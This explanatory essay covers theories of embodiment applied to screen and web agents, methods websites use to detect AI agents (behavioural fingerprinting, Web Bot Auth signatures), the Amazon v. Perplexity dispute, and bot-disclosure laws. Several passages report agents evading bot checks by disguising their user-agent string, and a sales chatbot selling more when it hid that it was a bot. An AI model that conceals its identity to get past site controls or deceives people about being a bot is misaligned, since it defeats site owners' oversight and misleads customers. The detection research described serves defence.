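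Etzioni, Lesh and Segal make the same case at more length in *Building Softbots for UNIX*. Software agents are cheap to build and test, and other researchers can copy them to repeat an experiment. Their environment is more realistic than a simulated room because people use it. Working with them also lets researchers avoid problems such as handling noisy sensors and representing liquids and shapes.

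The three researchers' own example was an early version of the Internet Softbot. They named it Rodney, which is also Brooks's first name. Its environment, UNIX and the networks attached to it, had some of the features that Brooks wanted robots to face. It was too large for any agent to model completely, and it changed constantly as people logged in, renamed files or connected new machines.

Mistakes there had real consequences too. If a softbot had to find the file called "core-dump" and delete it, a planner without safeguards could satisfy this goal by renaming someone's research paper "core-dump" and deleting the paper. Etzioni and colleagues therefore marked some goals as "find out", meaning the softbot must discover the answer without changing it.

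The two sides disagreed partly about whether the main problem is planning or perception. Etzioni's choice of environment saves a great deal of work if the problem is planning, but the softbot avoided most of the perception problem by reading typed output. User-like bots work in the same kind of environment, but they have to find small icons in screenshots and notice when a page has changed, so they face a mild form of the problem Brooks cared about.

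Brooks's validation argument, when applied to today's agents, oddly favors screen agents, which have no bodies, over avatar agents, which do. A screen agent that pays a bill on a bank's website has really paid it, and its test takes place in the environment where it will work. An avatar agent that boils an egg in a simulated kitchen has not boiled a real egg, and its success is little evidence of how it would do in a real kitchen.

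### Embodiment as a connection to an environment

Stan Franklin, who designed the e-mail agents Virtual Mattie and IDA, took a third position in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* (1997). He argued that software without a physical body can be intelligent, but only if it is embodied in another sense, as an autonomous agent "structurally coupled" to its environment. The term comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. For Franklin, it means that an agent's design fits its environment, so that the agent can sense what matters to its needs and act to meet them.

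Franklin's definition of an autonomous agent has four parts. The agent

1. is part of an environment,
2. senses that environment and acts on it over time,
3. pursues its own agenda, and
4. acts in ways that affect what it will sense later.

One of Franklin's examples of an agent is Sumpy, a program that moved around a UNIX file system, compressed some files, backed up others and put itself to sleep when the computer was busy. Franklin also counts a thermostat, whose whole environment is temperature, but excludes a hammer and a program that produces payroll cheques, because each is an instrument of the person who uses it, and that person is the one who acts.

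The agent that changes a delivery address clearly meets three of the four conditions. It works in the shop's pages, it reads and clicks, and each click affects the next page it sees. Whether it meets the remaining condition, having its own agenda, is doubtful because the customer supplies the goal. But Franklin does not require an agent to invent its own purposes. Sumpy's designers built in all four of its drives, and a thermostat's manufacturer builds in its single drive. The shopping agent at least chooses its own intermediate goals, such as finding the account page, so it has a better claim to an agenda than a macro that replays fixed clicks.

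Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *On Bots and Bacteria*, dropped the agenda and kept only the connection. By their definition, a system X is embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist:

- some possible states of E can change the state of X, and
- some possible states of X can change the state of E.

They wanted a definition that applied equally to robots and software. Without one, they argue, researchers can copy what physical bodies visibly do but not the causes behind it. They see this difficulty in Kushmerick's 1997 work on software agents and their bodies, which tried to apply lessons from the material world to software.

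Their demonstration was a program called Phenomorph, modelled on the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium either "runs", swimming smoothly, or "tumbles" and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less when it meets food, so it tends to keep going in a good direction. Phenomorph moved by following links and treated words chosen by the user as food. The more of these words it found on a web page, the more likely it was to run instead of tumble.

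Phenomorph responded to different pages in different ways, but it could not yet home in on relevant ones. It also fits the definition awkwardly, because web pages affected the program strongly while the program had little effect on the web beyond the traffic from its requests. An agent that fills in a form on a shop's website fits better, because it changes the shop's stored data.

If a screen agent has a body in this wide sense, the best candidate is the software that connects the model to the screen. It determines how sharp the screenshots are, which actions are available and how quickly they happen. Saunier, in *Bridging the gap between agent and environment*, describes the body as the missing piece in systems of software agents, whose designers generally concentrate on reasoning. For computer-use agents, the connecting software makes a large difference. In *HealthAdminBench*, the same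 Claude model, using screenshots, succeeded more than twice as often when it ran in different software.

Unlike an animal, such an agent can change bodies. *Future reasoning machines* discusses the idea of one artificial mind that moves among many bodies as the occasion requires. The same AI model could operate a browser and later a robot. "Embodied" therefore describes a model together with its current equipment.

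### Six senses of the word

*What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (Ziemke, 2003) sorts researchers' uses of the term into six groups. The table applies each one to three kinds of agent.

| Sense | What it requires | Screen agent | Avatar agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | The agent and its environment can affect each other | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Historical | The coupling developed through past interaction | If it learned by practice | If it learned by practice | If it learned by practice |
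| Physical | A physical body | No | No | Yes |
| Organismoid | A physical body with a form or senses like those of a living thing | No | No, although it may look human | Some, such as humanoid robots |
| Organismic | A living body | No | No | No |
| Social | Posture, gesture and facial expression play a part in dealing with others | No | If it uses them | If it uses them |

The historical sense of embodiment can distinguish agents that look alike from outside. Alexander Riegler, whom Ziemke cites, calls a system embodied if it has become competent in the environment where it developed. Computer programs can qualify if they result from self-organisation and not from explicit design. A model that learned to use a desktop through thousands of attempts therefore has some claim to embodiment that a script written by a programmer lacks, even if both click the same button.

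Physical embodiment excludes software agents. The data-centre computer that runs an agent does not count as its body, because the agent does not use that computer to reach the shop's "Save" button, and moving the agent to another machine does not change the task. This sense of embodiment is otherwise undemanding, since chairs and tables have physical bodies. Brooks's version is stricter because it also requires sensors and motors. Ziemke does not make that version a separate category, arguing that it is hard to say exactly what distinguishes a sensor or motor from any other channel of influence.

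The organismoid sense is about the shape of the body, which can take over some of the work of thinking. In one experiment that Ziemke describes, a small wheeled robot had two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears, but otherwise looked nothing like a cricket. The spacing helped the robot respond to certain sound frequencies, so its software had less processing to do.

A related argument is that if people understand "grasping an idea" through their experience of grasping objects, then a robot without a hand could hardly understand the phrase, and neither could a screen agent. Current language models regularly use such phrases correctly. That may or may not amount to understanding, but an agent evidently doesn't need a hand to act sensibly on an e-mail that contains such a phrase.

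Although an avatar looks like a body, avatar agents and screen agents get essentially the same verdict in five of the table's six rows. The only difference is social, because an avatar's position and gestures can communicate something to other people. Franklin mentions an intermediate case, Julia, a program that wandered around a text-based online world and talked to the people there. Julia had no visible form, but people could notice its location.

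### The objection that everything is embodied

Riegler objected that every system is coupled to its environment in some way, so the definition by Quick and colleagues excludes almost nothing. According to Ziemke, Quick and colleagues themselves gave the example of a granite outcrop in Antarctica. The rock is embodied under their definition because the wind wears it away and it alters the flow of the wind.

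The same holds for nearly all software, and even for a pocket calculator. A payroll program changes its state when it reads the hours people worked, and it changes the world when it produces their cheques.

Quick and colleagues accept that a system can be embodied in their sense without being interesting. They respond that embodiment comes in degrees, and suggest measuring the complexity of the relationship between a system and its environment. Part of that complexity is bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between the two. A thermostat that switches a boiler on or off sends one bit at a time. An agent that can click any of the 921,600 positions on a small screen can send up to log₂(921,600), or about 19.8 bits, with each click.

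Bandwidth alone would be a poor measure, because Monkey, the Android testing tool that taps at random, can have as many positions to choose from as a skilled agent. The measure would also have to capture how the taps depend on what is on the screen. Quick and colleagues allow for this by including the computational power of the interaction, but they offer the measure only as a possibility and report no values.

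Franklin's narrower definition excludes the rock, which has no agenda. It normally excludes the payroll program too, which fails the fourth condition because this month's cheques do not determine what it reads next month. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* also quotes a looser definition from a well-known textbook, under which an agent is anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. The payroll program would meet that definition if its input file counts as something it senses.

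But Franklin's approach depends heavily on the word "agenda". A word processor senses key presses and changes the screen, which affects what the user types next, so only its lack of an agenda keeps it from counting as an agent. Yet one could describe its automatic saving as a drive to preserve the document, much as Franklin describes a thermostat as having a drive to keep the temperature within a range.

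The objection therefore holds against the broadest sense of "embodied" but only partly against Franklin's. Even Franklin's sense doesn't help someone choose between a screen agent, an avatar agent and a robot, because all three qualify, so it is more useful for separating agents from tools. For most practical purposes, it is clearer to keep "embodied" for agents with a physical or virtual body and to say "interacts with its environment" for the rest. A title such as *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* makes sense only in one of the wider meanings, and a reader who expects a robot will misunderstand it.

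### Mixed reality as a property of displays

The meaning of "mixed reality" has widened in a similar way. In 1994, Paul Milgram and Fumio Kishino arranged displays along a line from an entirely real environment to an entirely virtual one. They used "mixed reality" for everything between the two ends, where a single display presents real and virtual objects together. A live picture of a street with computer-drawn arrows on it is near the real end and counts as augmented reality. A computer-generated meeting room with live video of a real person in it is nearer the virtual end and is called augmented virtuality.

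Richard Skarbez, Missie Smith and Mary Whitton revised this scheme in 2021 to define mixed reality by what a person perceives instead of by the display. Under their definition, mixed reality occurs when someone perceives real and virtual things at the same time, including through different senses. Someone in a virtual reality headset still feels gravity and the position of their own limbs, so ordinary virtual reality is mixed reality too, and no existing headset reaches the virtual end of the line.

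Neither scheme was made for classifying agents, but Thomas Holz and colleagues proposed one in 2011 for what they called mixed reality agents. It places an agent on three scales: how much agency it has, what kind of bodily presence it has, and how far it can sense and act in the virtual and physical parts of its environment. A cartoon guide that appears on a real museum floor through a visitor's glasses has a virtual body in a physical setting. If the guide can see the visitor but cannot move anything in the room, it can sense the physical world but not act on it.

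### The case for calling the web mixed reality

Gidey and colleagues cite both the 1994 continuum and the 2011 classification when they call the web "a different kind of mixed-reality environment". Their reasons are that people and software bots both act on the web and that the web connects virtual elements to things in the real world. They give the example of the Web of Things, which makes physical devices available through web technology. They therefore describe user-like bots as mixed-reality software agents.

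An example of what they have in mind would be a user-like bot that has to get a living room to 21 °C (an invented figure) through a heating system's web page.

1. The bot reads on the page that the room is at 17.5 °C and the target is 18 °C.
2. It clicks the "+" button six times, adding half a degree each time, and the page shows "Saved".
3. The website sends the new target to a controller in the house, which opens a valve on the radiator.
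4. The room warms up, and a thermometer reports the temperature back to the website.
5. The bot reloads the page and reads the new temperature.

The bot has changed something physical and observed the result through a browser. Gidey and colleagues reviewed a building-energy agent that processed data from physical sensors and set rules for managing the building, but a web page for human users is enough to give a bot the same kind of connection to the physical world.

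The bot in this example has access to a thermometer and a valve, which give it the physical sensor and actuator that Brooks required. But the heating system belongs to the house and works just as well without the bot, as a web shop works without the agent that shops there. The bot is using the house as equipment rather than as a body, like a person who turns up the heating from the office. It is much more reasonable to count the valve as part of the body of a control program that is built into the heating system and has no other way to sense or act.

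### Testing the claim against the display

By Milgram and Kishino's 1994 definition, the heating page is not mixed reality, because it shows buttons and a number about a real room but not the room itself. If the page showed live video of the room with a temperature label drawn over the radiator, it would be augmented reality. But the bot could control the heating in the same way with or without the video. The definition depends on what a viewer sees, while Gidey and colleagues are interested in what an agent can affect.

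Under the 2021 revision, someone who sits in the living room and turns up the heating on a phone might be experiencing mixed reality, because they see the virtual button and feel the real warmth. The bot receives only screenshots and feels nothing, so the same page could be part of a mixed reality for the person but not for the bot.

The bot does well in two respects on the scales of Holz and colleagues. It pursues a goal, and it can sense and change both the page and, indirectly, the room. But it has no virtual or physical body. Their classification covers agents embodied in a mixed reality, so the bot is at best a marginal case, and citing the classification does not by itself justify the label for user-like bots in general.

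The two reasons that Gidey and colleagues give for calling the web mixed reality also apply too widely. People and bots meet in entirely virtual game worlds, so sharing an environment doesn't make it mixed reality. Physical effects aren't enough either, because although a web shop sends real parcels, a phone call to a caretaker can also get the heating turned up. If every channel with physical effects counted as mixed reality, telephones would count, and the term would be too broad, like the definition of embodiment that covers granite.

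The wider usage does draw attention to a difference that people who build agents can easily overlook, between a page that controls a device and one that only stores an address. If the room warms by 2 °C an hour, it needs an hour and three quarters to get from 17.5 °C to 21 °C. A bot that checks two seconds after its last click will still read 17.5 °C and may conclude that the clicks failed. "Saved" means only that the website has recorded the target. Direct sunlight on the thermometer, an open window or someone turning the dial by hand can also change the reading or the target. A bot can quickly reset the target, but the fuel already burned can't be recovered.

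Calling a user-like bot a "mixed-reality agent" loses the distinction that made the term useful. A developer who reads the term will probably expect a headset, a camera or an object placed in a room, each of which brings problems that a web page does not have, such as keeping a virtual object steady while the viewer's head moves. The label also suggests that user-like bots in general have physical effects, although a bot that edits a spreadsheet may have none. "A bot that controls a connected device through its web page" is longer, but it makes clear that the developer should test the delay, the sensor and what happens if the bot sets the heating to 30 °C while nobody is at home.

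## How websites and people can tell that a user is a bot

Everyone in a virtual station can see an avatar join the queue, but an agent that buys a ticket on a website appears only as page requests and clicks from a customer's account. A clerk who opens the order later sees a name and a card payment. Gidey and colleagues warn that user-like bots can easily pass the tests that sites use to keep bots out. Such bots could then send spam, overload a platform or use it unfairly.

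Even harmless agents matter to a site's owner, because a shop may need to know who is visiting to sell advertising, count its visitors or limit each person to two concert tickets. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites figures from the internet company Cloudflare, according to which AI bots, including crawlers, made up 8.7% of web page traffic in 2025.

### What a site can observe

A browser sends websites a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser and its version. Any program can send any string, and many agents run in an ordinary version of Chrome or a closely related browser, so their strings look the same as those of human users. A site can also publish a robots.txt file with rules for automated visitors, but following them is voluntary.

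The network address shows where a request comes from. An agent running on a company's cloud computer connects from a data centre, which few shoppers do. An agent in the customer's own browser shares the customer's home connection, so the address doesn't distinguish the agent from the customer.

Code on the page can read properties of the browser, such as the screen size, time zone and installed fonts. It can also record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer. People type unevenly and move the mouse along a curve. In tests by Wang and colleagues, agents typed faster and more regularly, if they pressed keys at all, and their pointers jumped straight to the target.

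### Two attempts to tell agents from people

Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and reply in a forum. Each visitor received a separate copy of the site, so the researchers knew who had produced which data. Seven agents, including ChatGPT agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students made another 546 in total. The researchers then trained a detector, FP-Agent, to classify each visitor as a person or as one of the seven agents.

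They report its accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of visits labelled "Comet" that really came from Comet, and recall is the share of Comet's visits that received the label. If the detector labels 100 visits "Comet", is right about 90 of them and misses another 30, its precision is 0.90, its recall is 90/120 = 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.82. These are the averages over all eight kinds of visitor:

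| What the detector used | Tasks it had trained on | A task it had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Browser properties | 0.82 | not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Most of the errors behind the detector's 0.82 score came from confusing three agents whose browsers looked identical on the same computer, rather than from mistaking agents for people. The lower scores on unseen tasks are a better guide to how well it would work on real websites, which differ far more from one another than three practice tasks do.

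The perfect score also comes from a small number of people. The researchers tested the detector on a fifth of the data, which would include about 109 visits by students. Zero errors in 109 visits is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.7%, and repeated visits by the same student weaken the evidence further. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 human visitors a day could turn away about 2,700 of them. A site that uses such a detector would do better to ask suspected agents for confirmation than to block them.

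Older detectors have a different weakness. They recognise only people and bots, so they have to put an AI agent in one group or the other. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that two such detectors misclassified 39.1% and 34.5% of agents as people. When the researchers added a third category for agents, their detectors identified the agents perfectly in all 30 training runs. The detectors relied on a trace of the software that operates the browser, not on how the agents reason, so the result may not carry over to agents built on other software.

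Cloudflare's free, widely available controls against AI bots were much less effective. When Wang and colleagues switched them on, six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. The controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself and Cloudflare lists it as a known bot.

### How an agent can sign its requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent prove which service it belongs to. It uses a pair of keys: a private key that makes signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the method, which for a visit to a web shop works like this:

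1. The agent's provider publishes its public key at a fixed web address that it controls.
2. Before the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign part of the request. The signature covers at least the shop's name and the address of the public key, and it carries a creation time and an expiry time.
3. The agent sends the request with the signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the address of the key.
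4. The shop fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a copy.
5. The shop checks that the key matches the signature and that the signature has not expired.
6. If the check succeeds, the shop can attribute the visit to that address, and then allow, limit or block it under its own rules.

A shop can also respond to an unsigned request by asking for a signature.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the provider's private key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show whether the agent is harmless, who operates it or whether it has permission to be there. It also doesn't show which customer sent the agent, because the protocol doesn't cover user identity or delegation of authority. The shop still has to rely on the customer's login to identify the customer.

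If the signature covers only the shop's name, anyone who intercepts the request can reuse the signature on any page of that shop until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. An agent can restrict reuse to one page by also signing the page's URL. Protecting the new street in an address form requires an additional, optional checksum of the form's contents.

Only some companies have adopted the protocol. According to *web-bot-auth*, a blog article about it, OpenAI signs the requests of its Operator agent, Google is experimenting with signatures, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Amazon's cloud division can check them. The article gives April 2026 as the deadline for submitting the specifications for approval, but in September the protocol was still a working group's draft. Wang and colleagues list OpenAI's Atlas browser, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that did not use it.

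Providers have a reason not to sign their agents. Manus identified itself and could not finish the tasks, while agents that didn't identify themselves could. Signing will remain unattractive as long as sites use it mainly to decide which agents to block, but it becomes worthwhile if signed agents get something in return, such as fewer bot tests.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over Perplexity's Comet browser, whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts that Amazon refused permission before Comet's release, and that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon's complaint alleged that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert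 AI agent access to marketplace*.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law against unauthorised computer access, and on a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court barred Perplexity from giving its users' assistants access to the store while the case continued. Perplexity appealed. Its central argument was that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

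On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed and lifted the ban. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to consider how the 1986 law applies to such agents. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sets out the reasoning:

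- The law applies to whoever gains access without permission, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation.
- The assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot be the one that gains access.
- The customer uses the tool, from the customer's own computer. The access is therefore the customer's and not Perplexity's.
- Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an agent, and courts should interpret unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused.

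The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in this law and to the facts of the case. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

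Amazon then changed its approach. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The evening before the filing, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse, whose users saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

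### The customer or a separate visitor

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept their refusals. A spokesperson quoted by Constantin said Amazon wants agents to "operate openly and respect service provider decisions". Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, seems to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of the store. At Muse's launch, Meta said the agent can use passwords and payment details without seeing them.

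Perplexity argues that people have a right to choose which AI they use, and that Amazon wants them to keep seeing its ads. Both companies have money at stake, but outside groups also took sides. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' association, filed a brief supporting Amazon. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the laws.

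The best argument for treating the agent as the customer is that the customer has the account, gives the order and pays. Shops don't treat a screen reader as a separate visitor, though it is also software between the customer and the page, but a screen reader doesn't choose products. Ropes & Gray note that Comet's assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as on the customer. Perplexity therefore has some influence over what the customer buys. If the assistant orders ten lamps instead of one, the shop has good reason to ask which company's software did it.

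Where the agent runs may also matter. The court emphasised that customers gained access through their own computers. When an agent runs in the cloud, as OpenAI's Dots do, its provider does more of what the court said the customer did. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at what a provider does to help its users. He thinks a provider that does enough could become the legally responsible party, though nobody yet knows how much that would take.

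Goldman also warns that if sites can forbid agents in their terms, people may break a contract without realising it, because few of them check the terms of every site they visit. However, Amazon had made its wishes clear, and site owners need some power to refuse visitors to stop attacks.

A customer can be responsible for an agent's order without the agent being hidden from the shop. The agent could sign its requests so that the shop knows which software is involved. This would meet Amazon's demand for openness but not its demand for a veto, which is the real subject of the two companies' dispute.

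### When people think that software is in control

An avatar's body does not reveal whether a person or a computer controls it. *Avatars Versus Agents* (2015), a meta-analysis by Jesse Fox and colleagues of experiments in virtual reality and games, found that characters influenced participants more when participants believed a person was in control.

A character's behaviour can matter more than whether people believe a person controls it. In a 2010 experiment by Astrid von der Pütten and colleagues, participants talked to a virtual character that they believed was either another person's avatar or a program. This belief had almost no effect on how they judged the character or behaved towards it, but whether the character reacted to them as they spoke did have an effect. One experiment can easily miss an effect that appears in an average over many, so the two findings are compatible.

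Disclosing that a bot is a bot can have a very large effect when it has no visible character. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, made by employees or a chatbot. The chatbot sold as well as skilled employees when it didn't disclose that it was a chatbot. Purchases fell by about 80% when it disclosed this at the start of the call. The study covered only one kind of sales call, but it shows why a seller might prefer not to disclose that a caller is a bot.

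### Disclosure rules

Disclosure laws mostly cover conversation. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This covers talking avatars as well as chatbots. A narrower California law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Since January 2026, California has also required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could think it was human. The companion chatbot law exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game.

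An agent that clicks through a shop's pages falls largely outside these rules, because it deals with a server. If it writes to a seller to negotiate a price, the EU rule would probably apply, because a person may read the message and answer it. The California law of 2019 might not apply, because it defines a bot as an account whose actions are all or nearly all automated, and the customer may sometimes use the account without the agent.

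### Rules that agents can read

Gidey and colleagues also describe an approach based on earlier research into web agents. Platforms would publish their norms and policies, with penalties for breaking them, in a form that agents can read, understand and acknowledge, much as human users accept terms of service. Agents that complied would gain trust and the right to take part, and might help revise the norms. For example, a ticket site could state that an agent must sign its requests, may buy at most two tickets per customer and will lose access for a month if it buys more.

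A website's policy for agents can go further than robots.txt, which mainly tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Current agents can already read such a policy in plain English, but have difficulty determining whether to obey it. Developers train agents to distrust instructions on web pages, and a site's genuine policy can look much like an attacker's text. Publishing policies at a fixed, verifiable address would help.

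Penalties are harder to design, because an agent has no money and does not suffer from being banned. Suspending the account punishes the customer, who may not have known what the agent was doing. Blocking the provider's signing address punishes the company that can fix the fault, but also every other customer who uses its agent. A dishonest provider can avoid the block, because Web Bot Auth does not stop it from switching to a new address. Blocking therefore works best on providers with a reputation to lose.
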